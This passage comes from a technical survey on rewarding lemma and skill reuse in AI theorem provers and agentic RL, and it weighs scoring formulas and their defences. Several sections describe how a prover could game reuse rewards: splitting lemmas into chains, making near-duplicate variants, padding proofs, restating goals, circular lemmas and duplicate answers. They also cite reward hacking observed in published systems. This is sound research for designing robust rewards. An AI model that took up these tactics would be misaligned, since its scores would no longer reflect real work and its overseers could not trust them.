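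Their own system averages each skill's score over four similar tasks. It keeps the skill only if that average is positive and in the top 20%, and if the skill is not too similar to one already stored. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the system succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% when it stored every new skill. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 78.1% and 75.0%.

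The gains are modest, and the scores are noisy. If a task succeeds half the time, the difference between two groups of four attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.35 from chance alone. Averaging over four tasks halves that, but some useless skills will still appear to help. The test also uses the tasks the skill came from, so a hint that fits only those tasks could score well. A prover would need to measure the gain on other theorems. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another control, in which two episodes in every training group run without skills.

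*Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discourages redundant skills with less computation. It rewards a new skill by the result of the attempt it came from, minus the best running success rate among the existing skills retrieved for that task. A new skill from a successful attempt gets a reward of 0.1 if the best existing skill succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.8 if it succeeds 20% of the time. This rewards filling gaps in the library, but the reward is given before anyone knows whether the new skill will help with another task.

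*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also includes savings from reuse in the reward. It reduces each successful attempt to a series of basic actions, such as exploring or picking something up. A compression algorithm finds sequences of up to four actions that recur across successful attempts. The reward then subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of sequences needed to cover the attempt. A twelve-action attempt that splits into four recurring sequences gets a third of the penalty of one whose twelve actions must each be covered separately.

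In a cooking game, this method succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for ordinary GRPO and 64.0% for a penalty on length alone. Under the length penalty, the agent learned to follow recipes too literally and burned food that was already cooked. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, however, the method beat the length penalty by only two tasks in 134, so most of its advantage over GRPO there came from shorter attempts.

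Scoring by frequency also had a weakness in the cooking game. When the algorithm drew its sequences from a store of past successes as well as the current batch, patterns from easy recipes crowded out those needed for hard ones. The agent solved 9.0% of the hard recipes with the store and 18.5% without it. A prover trained mostly on easy theorems could similarly undervalue the lemmas that hard theorems need.

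### Stored skills or plain context

A model may not need a library if it can keep its earlier work in its context, the text it can read while answering. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContinualSkillBench* with series of 100 related tasks, ordered from easy to hard so that later tasks could use skills from earlier ones. The agent received feedback after every task. In one condition it could also write and revise a library of skills, which were instruction files that sometimes contained code. The researchers did not train the models or reward reuse.

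| Condition, from Guan and colleagues | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 0.469 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback kept in context | 0.585 |
| Context and feedback, plus a skill library | 0.582 |

These averages cover two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks in law, finance and healthcare. Experience clearly helped, but writing it up as skills added nothing on average.

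The average combines two kinds of task with different results. The library did better than context alone in five of the six combinations of model and subject, and tied in the sixth, when an answer had to match exactly, but context alone did better in five of the six when a language model graded open-ended answers. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found a similar split, in which learned skills helped most with clear, repeatable workflows and could hurt open-ended work. Theorem proving is closer to the exact-match tasks. A prover's library may also grow too large to fit in any context, whereas a series of 100 tasks is short enough for context alone to be a competitive alternative.

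Guan and colleagues also compared libraries across the benchmark's five subjects, which include mathematics and office work. GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, wrote 384 skills, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. Another language model rated the skills for qualities such as generality and clear steps. GPT-4o's skills averaged 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's averaged 7.94. A reward for each skill stored would therefore have given GPT-4o nearly twice as much for the lower-rated library.

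## How trivial, over-specialised and circular lemmas can earn credit

Rewards for uses or savings have weaknesses too. Made-up examples isolate them better than experiments, in which many things change at once.

### Three lemmas under three scores

Suppose a library contains the three lemmas below, with invented numbers. For the last column, the prover solves 50 of 100 held-out theorems without a library, then tries again with each lemma separately, using the same amount of compute.

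| Invented lemma | Steps in its proof | Reuse count | Saving | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 40 | −1 | 0 |
| Useful | 12 | 6 | 54 | 4 |
| Over-specialised | 12 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the reward r + λS with λ = 0.1, the reuse count adds 4 for the trivial lemma, 0.6 for the useful one and 0.1 for the over-specialised one. Training would therefore push the prover towards one-step lemmas. The saving formula ranks the useful lemma first, because a lemma saves nothing if it has a one-step proof or only one use.

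TroVE's one-line functions show that real libraries can contain heavily used but trivial entries. Lean libraries may show the same pattern. Asher and Pellegrino found that reused declarations (theorems, definitions and so on) tend to be short in two AI-generated libraries, Atlas and CSLib Frontier. Short lemmas can still be valuable, but a reuse count doesn't show which ones are.

Saving and marginal gain can also differ. If the prover easily finds the useful lemma's 12 steps whenever it needs them, the saving is still 54 but the marginal gain is zero. The opposite can happen with a lemma used only once. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu et al., 2026) describes LemmaNet, an agent that writes helper lemmas for proofs about C programs. In one program, a loop moves a pointer forward two characters at a time, and the agent must prove that the pointer never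 falls behind its starting point. The software-generated proof task buries this fact in about 30 lines of detail about memory and integer sizes. One of LemmaNet's helper lemmas is, in effect, that if address p is not after address q in the same block of memory, p is still not after q when q moves forward.

If only one proof cites a lemma, the lemma's saving is −1, even though it may have made that proof possible. LemmaNet outperformed two earlier agents by 26.8% to 51.7%, but that comparison covers the whole system rather than individual lemmas.

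### Four ways to raise a score

A prover can also raise its score without finding better lemmas. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how four changes affect three scores.

| Change | Total citations | Lemmas with at least two uses | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a 12-step lemma with one use into a chain of four | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 | −1 → −4 |
| Replace a 12-step lemma with six uses by three variants with two uses each | 6 → 6 | 1 → 3 | 54 → 30 |
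| Pad a 2-step proof with ten uses to 50 steps | 10 → 10 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 440 |
| Show a 12-step lemma in 60 prompts instead of 20 | 2 → 6 | 1 → 1 | 10 → 54 |

In the first row, the prover divides the 12 steps among four lemmas. Each lemma after the first cites the one before it, and the target theorem's proof cites only the last. This creates three citations inside the library and one outside it, but the reasoning is the same. If each citation counts as one step, the total length is 16 steps, compared with 12 for a proof with no lemmas.

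Chains like this appear in Atlas and CSLib Frontier, where more than half the text is in declarations with exactly one use. Asher and Pellegrino report that most of these declarations feed into further ones. Their study does not link the chains to a reuse reward. A prover may create them anyway, because dividing a long proof into named steps can make it easier to write and check. A reward for total citations would also give the prover credit for every link.

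The second row matters for rules like SAGE's, which give the same bonus however many later tasks use a skill. If each reused lemma earns one bonus, three variants earn three. Proving all three in full lowers the total saving, because the library then contains three 12-step proofs instead of one. But the prover could prove one variant in full and derive each of the other two from it in one step. The library and the six citations would then take 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 steps, compared with 72 for proofs without lemmas. The saving of 52 steps is almost as large as with a single lemma, so the saving formula does little to discourage variants that are this easy to derive.

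In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 translated a textbook into Lean. One theorem in the book applies to a certain kind of square matrix of any size, but the agent proved seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. A bonus for each theorem would have rewarded the agent seven times for proving less than the general theorem.

Padding a lemma's proof increases the measured saving because the formula uses the padded length to calculate how many steps the proofs would need without the lemma. With a 2-step proof and ten uses, the formula compares 12 steps with 20. If the proof is padded to 50 steps, it compares 60 steps with 500, though nobody would have written those 500 steps. Measured against the original 20, the padded version has a saving of −40. A designer can prevent this by keeping the baseline fixed or by computing n from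 the shortest known proof.

AI-written proofs are already long without such a reward. Asher and Pellegrino report median lengths of 22 to 49 tokens in AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in human-written ones. A saving formula that used those lengths without adjustment could overstate what the lemmas save.

The last row involves no change to the lemma. Suppose that two equally good lemmas each get used in 10% of the proofs whose prompts include them. If one appears in 60 prompts and the other in 20, they get about six and two uses. If the system then divides the next 80 appearances in proportion to past uses, the first lemma gets 60 again. An accidental lead can therefore last indefinitely, much as early entries kept their advantage in FERMAT.

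If two lemmas each have a 10% chance of being used when shown, dividing uses by showings gives both 0.1 on average, but the estimates are noisy. Each lemma has about a one-in-eight chance of no uses in 20 showings. The rate also depends on where the system shows a lemma, since one shown only for closely related problems will look better. Choosing at random among the relevant lemmas would make the comparison fairer but would sometimes leave out the best one. DreamProver largely avoids this problem by putting its whole library in every prompt, which is practical for fewer than 100 lemmas but not for 20,000.

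### Restated goals

A Lean proof can cite only statements that the kernel has already accepted, so a lemma can't simply cite itself. A proof by induction can use the same statement for a smaller number because repeating this step eventually reaches a starting case.

The kernel has no objection to a restated goal. This example uses `consecutive_even` from the earlier Lean code:

```lean
lemma swapped (a b : ℕ) : 2 ∣ b * (b + 1) + a * (a + 1) :=
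  dvd_add (consecutive_even b) (consecutive_even a)

theorem sum_of_products (m n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ m * (m + 1) + n * (n + 1) :=
  swapped n m
```

The lemma `swapped` is the target theorem `sum_of_products` with different letters. Both proofs are correct, but the lemma only moves the work into its own proof. It could still get a high reuse count, because reinforcement learning often samples many proofs of the same theorem. If 32 accepted proofs of `sum_of_products` cite `swapped`, the lemma's reuse count is 32. Counting distinct theorems instead of proofs reduces this to 1, though near-copies among the target theorems would raise it again.

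Prompts that require an answer as well as a proof have a similar loophole. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give the example of finding every real x such that x² = 4. A prover can answer "the set of all x such that x² = 4", and Lean will accept a proof that this is correct. They point out that this shortcut leads to reward hacking, in which training reinforces a way of earning the reward without doing the task. They let their prover propose new answers only when all the suggested answers are integers or decimals, which closes the loophole but rules out new answers that are formulas or sets.

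Restated goals are harder to exclude because a good lemma can also make the target theorem immediate. Nagashima and Goc (2026), in *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL*, use an example about two programs that reverse a list. The first, `rev1`, moves items one at a time onto a second list. The second, `rev2`, reverses everything after the first item and then puts that item at the end. The target is that the two agree when `rev1` starts with an empty second list, written []:

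rev1 xs [] = rev2 xs

A direct proof by induction runs into trouble because the second list is no longer empty after one move. The helpful lemma covers any second list ys, with + joining two lists:

rev1 xs ys = rev2 xs + ys

Setting ys to [] in the lemma about lists gives the target at once, so Dong and colleagues' rule of discarding any lemma that directly implies the theorem could exclude it. Unlike `swapped`, this lemma is easier to prove than its target, even though it is more general.

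### Useful, provable and easier

The Abduction Prover looks for lemmas that are useful for proving the target, provable, and easier to prove than the target. Two extreme cases show why one condition is not enough. The target follows immediately from the lemma "False", because anything follows from a contradiction, but nobody can prove that lemma. The lemma "True" is trivial to prove but makes the target no easier.

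The program tests usefulness by temporarily assuming the candidate lemmas and running Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automated proof tool, on the target. It also searches for counterexamples to remove false candidates. The third condition has no quick test. Nagashima and Goc say a lemma meets it only after the program has proved the lemma with less computing than the target would need.

One way to combine the conditions, which goes beyond their paper, is to multiply two probabilities:

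chance of proving the lemma × chance of proving the target with the lemma

Suppose a direct attempt at the target succeeds 2% of the time. With invented numbers for the other attempts, the product behaves as follows.

| Proposed lemma | Chance of proving it | Chance of proving the target with it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| True | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Restated goal | 2% | 100% | 2% |
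| Useful lemma | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Only the useful lemma gives a better chance of proving the theorem than the 2% from one direct attempt. Using the lemma takes two searches, one to prove it and one to prove the theorem from it, so two direct attempts are a fairer comparison. They would succeed about 4% of the time, and the useful lemma beats that too. Once the lemma is in the library, proving a similar theorem takes only the second search. But a lemma that restates the goal gets a perfect score on the second search, so a reward based on that search alone would favour restated goals.

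The main drawback is the amount of computation required. If success is rare, it takes hundreds of attempts to distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% one. The Abduction Prover doesn't estimate these probabilities, and its paper illustrates the design mainly through the list example.

### Lemmas that prove each other

Two lemmas can also prove each other. In the list example, the Abduction Prover can consider a second lemma that is the first with its two sides swapped. Assuming either one makes the other easy to prove. The program keeps both links in its search graph because either lemma might be the one it can prove independently. Its final proof must come from a part of the graph with no cycles. If the program gave credit as soon as one statement followed from another, each lemma would earn credit from the other before the program had proved either.

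Circularity is harder to notice when it comes from merging the libraries of separate runs. Suppose that run 1 proves B in 12 steps and derives A from it in one, while run 2 proves A in 12 steps and derives B from it in one. The kernel accepts both runs. If a program then merges the libraries and keeps only the shortest proof of each statement, it keeps the two one-step proofs and discards both independent ones. The kernel will reject the merged library because each remaining proof depends on the other lemma. Keeping one of the 12-step proofs fixes this.

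Circular dependencies can also arise when agents divide up a project and each assumes a result that another is still working on. Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University, gives agents a shared record of these dependencies. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Claude agents used Prove2Me in August 2026 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A platform with a shared record can check for cycles before it accepts a proof or awards credit.

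### Which failures have occurred

Some of these failures have turned up in real systems, while others are so far only consequences of the scoring formulas.

| Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trivial entries with many uses | Observed in TroVE |
| Over-specialised lemmas | Observed in LEGO-Prover, including the product of powers of 2 and 3 |
| Chains of lemmas with one use each | Observed in Atlas and CSLib Frontier |
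| Duplicates and narrow variants | Observed in LEGO-Prover, in Vallander's theorem generator and in the textbook project of Meek and colleagues |
| Restated goals | Observed in LEGO-Prover, and nearly so in DreamProver's proof about gradient descent |
| False claims to credit | Observed in EURISKO |
| Early entries that attract too much work | Observed in FERMAT, but not measured for lemmas in prompts |
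| Proofs padded to raise a saving score | Derived from the formula |
| Needless citations added to earn a bonus | Derived from SAGE's rule |
| Lemmas from separate runs that prove each other | Derived, although the Abduction Prover handles such pairs within one search |

None of the observed cases comes from a theorem prover trained with a reward for reuse. They show that provers write poor lemmas even without one, but not how much a reuse reward would worsen the problem. EURISKO is the closest to a direct test, since its heuristic H59 gained a higher rating by exploiting the credit system. Padding is also plausible under a reuse reward, because the model in Bailey and colleagues' experiment padded its statements when it was rewarded for difficulty.

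### Choosing which uses count

If lemmas earn credit only for uses in proofs of given target theorems, citations between lemmas no longer count. A prover therefore can't gain credit by splitting a lemma into a chain or by using two lemmas to prove each other. But a general lemma that supports many other lemmas also earns nothing if it never appears directly in a target proof.

A designer could follow the dependencies down from each target and credit every lemma underneath, but then all four lemmas in the chain would earn credit again. Dividing a fixed amount of credit equally among the lemmas in each proof reduces this problem, but a prover competing with others for credit can still gain by splitting its lemmas. Suppose a proof depends on one lemma from prover A and one from prover B, so each prover gets half the credit. If A splits its lemma into four, A gets four-fifths.

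Scoring lemmas on held-out theorems means over-specialised lemmas earn much less reward, but it leaves fewer theorems for training. The method fails if the held-out set contains near-copies of the training theorems, so ProofEvolve removed about a quarter of its held-out theorems. If the same held-out theorems supply the reward in every round, training will gradually fit the library to them, so the final test needs a fresh set.

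A trivial lemma can still score well on held-out theorems if the score is a reuse count. The hypothetical lemma with 40 uses applies almost everywhere, so new proofs would probably cite it just as often.

### Removing a lemma and trying again

The most direct way to test whether a lemma is needed is to remove it and see whether the prover can still prove the theorems that cited it. The Abduction Prover does something similar after Sledgehammer finds a proof, removing one of the lemmas the proof used and running Sledgehammer again, for up to 15 rounds on the main goal. In a schematic example, the first proof uses lemmas 2 and 3, so both would earn credit under a reuse count, even though lemma 2 alone is enough.

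This would catch the needless citations that SAGE's rule allows. It would also give little credit to a trivial lemma, since the prover can easily replace one step. Padding a lemma's proof would not earn it more credit.

The test takes a lot of compute. For 1,000 lemmas with ten uses each, retrying every affected proof 32 times would take 320,000 attempts. A designer can test a random sample of lemmas instead, but then most lemmas get no score.

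Duplicates also distort the results. If a library contains three variants of a useful lemma, removing any one of them may have no effect because the prover can use another. Each variant then scores zero, and a program that drops every zero-scoring lemma would delete all three. To avoid this, the program would need to measure the effect of removing similar lemmas together, or delete one lemma at a time and retest after each deletion.

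### Screening out trivial lemmas

A defence that takes less compute is to run automated tactics on every proposed lemma and discard any that the tactics prove immediately. Meek and colleagues used a strict version of this to check whether an AI-written project repeats Mathlib. They ran a Lean tactic that searches for a proof from a single existing theorem, and counted a statement as unoriginal if one Mathlib theorem was enough to prove it. The same check, applied to Isabelle's library, would probably have caught Llama's reused rule about powers.

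The screen does not address over-specialised lemmas, which can have long proofs. A prover could also learn to pass the screen by cluttering a trivial statement until the automation can't prove it. Some easy lemmas are also useful. Kaliszyk and Urban found a new proof that relied on facts as simple as −1 × −1 = 1. Meek and colleagues consider a small number of unoriginal theorems healthy, because naming a fact can keep later proofs short. A library could keep these lemmas without rewarding the prover for them.

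### Merging equivalent lemmas

Merging duplicates removes the extra bonuses for variants, but a program first has to recognise the variants as duplicates. Recognising them can be a problem even when the items are numbers. Lin and colleagues trained their prover to write one proof that works for several possible answers to a problem. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof for one answer and 2 if Lean accepts the proof for at least two distinct answers.

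A second answer to a problem can expose a bad translation into Lean. In one problem, the task is to find how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets four. The Lean version left out the four and required only a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 passed. The original has only one answer, so the Lean statement must be wrong.

A prover could have doubled its reward by listing 2 and 2.00 as different answers. Lin and colleagues therefore added algebra software that checks whether new answers are equal before counting them as distinct. A reward for distinct lemmas needs the same kind of check, but it is much harder to test whether two theorems are equivalent.

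Comparing the wording of lemmas doesn't reveal that 0 + t = t and t = 0 + t are duplicates. A stronger test is to try to prove each lemma from the other with automated tactics. A library of 1,000 lemmas has 499,500 pairs, and ten seconds in each direction would take about 116 days on one processor. Comparing only lemmas that already look similar would take much less time, but would miss duplicates that look different.

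The stronger test can also pass two easy lemmas as equivalent when they have nothing in common. If the program can prove A and B separately, it can also prove that each implies the other. The screen for trivial lemmas therefore has to come first, and the program should also check that the proof of each implication uses the lemma it assumes.

Merging an equation with its reverse can remove a useful lemma. Automated tactics such as `simp` usually apply equations from left to right, so the two forms have different effects. A library can store both and split one bonus between them.

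### Charging for library size

A fixed penalty for each stored lemma makes variants less rewarding without having to identify them. Suppose the penalty is ten steps, added to the length of the lemma's proof. The useful lemma's saving then drops from 54 to 44, while the saving from three separately proved variants drops from 30 to zero. If the prover derives two of the variants from the first in one step each, their saving drops from 52 to 22. The saving from the chain of four drops to −44, compared with −11 for the single lemma.

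The padded proof still scores 430, so a fixed baseline is still needed alongside the charge. A charge can also discourage good lemmas before they have been reused enough to show their value. A 12-step lemma with two uses saves ten steps, which the charge cancels exactly, but dropping the lemma would be a mistake if it will be used four more times. A trial period would help. DreamProver, for example, puts new lemmas through at least one wake stage before it can remove them.

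### MathlibLemma and human review

Human reviewers can look for things that none of these scores measures. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for useful facts missing from Mathlib, then submitted a few results to Mathlib's volunteer reviewers. The table shows how many statements remained after each stage.

| Stage, from Liu and colleagues | Statements |
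|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 proposed them after reading 109 Mathlib files | 9,148 |
| GPT-5.1 judged them true | 6,150 |
| Lean accepted the wording | 4,317 |
| An automated tactic did not prove them at once | 4,028 |
| At least one model proved them | 1,506 |
| The team submitted them to Mathlib | 6 |
| Mathlib's reviewers accepted them | 3 |

The automated tactic removed 289 statements as trivial, or about 7% of those that reached it. The earlier judging stage removed far more and made many mistakes. Of 53 rejected statements from that stage that the team checked, 46% were true.

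Liu and colleagues chose the six submissions by hand and tidied their names and proofs. Reviewers rejected one because Mathlib already covered it, and the team did not pursue two others. Six is too few to estimate the quality of the remaining 1,500, but the rejected lemma shows that a redundant statement can pass every automated stage. The team acknowledges that other restatements of Mathlib's facts may remain.

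One accepted lemma is that two random variables have the same central moments (measures of spread and shape, such as variance) if they are equal except on a set of probability zero. Mathematicians would usually take this for granted, but it belongs in Mathlib because a later proof may need it in exactly this form. Measuring how much the lemma saves in past proofs would miss this value.

The language models cost about $700, or 46 cents per proved lemma, excluding reviewers' time, which is scarcer than money. Liu and colleagues argue against submitting all 1,506 lemmas because the volunteer reviewers would have to check each one for redundancy, generality, naming and style. They haven't yet measured whether the lemmas help a prover with other theorems.

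Textbooks offer a different external standard, because they show where an author thought reuse was appropriate. Meek and colleagues extract pairs of textbook results in which one depends on the other, then check whether the Lean proof of the later result cites the earlier one by name. This check can reveal when a prover proves a fact again instead of citing it. It misses dependencies that pass through a helper lemma or an automated tactic, and it works only for subjects with a suitable book.

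### Duplication in large AI-written libraries

Measurements from large Lean libraries suggest that exact duplicates are not the main problem. Asher and Pellegrino found that 1–2% of theorems in the four AI-generated libraries appear twice, about the same as the 2% in Mathlib. Repeated proof text makes up no more than 2% of those libraries, compared with 6% and 8% of two smaller human-written libraries, though small libraries tend to score higher on this measure.

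These counts probably miss variants that use different wording. They also don't show how often authors repeat the same reasoning inside longer proofs. Proofs in the AI-generated libraries contain 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones, including Mathlib. Other proofs can't cite these claims. The AI-generated libraries also mark 14% to 37% of their declarations as private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with at most 4% in the human-written libraries.

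A reward for reuse could help by encouraging a prover to turn some of these claims into shared lemmas. But part of the difference may come from the libraries' different purposes. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, close to the lower end of the AI-generated range. However, only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the whole difference.

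Asher and Pellegrino left the largest AI-written proofs out of these measurements because they considered them too resource-intensive to build and analyse. One is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, roughly 18 times as much as Mathlib. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives the number of declarations as 2.05 million. These totals don't show how many of the declarations repeat one another.

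Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the shared platform, and that the final proof depends on 29,511 of them. About 97% were therefore used, but not necessarily reused, since each could have served only one later theorem. The project also contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to individual proof files, or about 18 for every theorem. If two files need the same local lemma, the agents may have to prove it separately in each. Anthropic notes that the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

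AI systems write and maintain all of Tau Ceti, one of the four libraries that Asher and Pellegrino measured. People direct and review its plans, and contributions go through adversarial review. Its stated aims include reuse and generality, and 42% of its declarations are used outside the file that defines them, compared with 14% in Atlas and 29% in Mathlib. That is encouraging, but the figures also depend on how each library divides its material into files, and the libraries differ in subject, size and human supervision.
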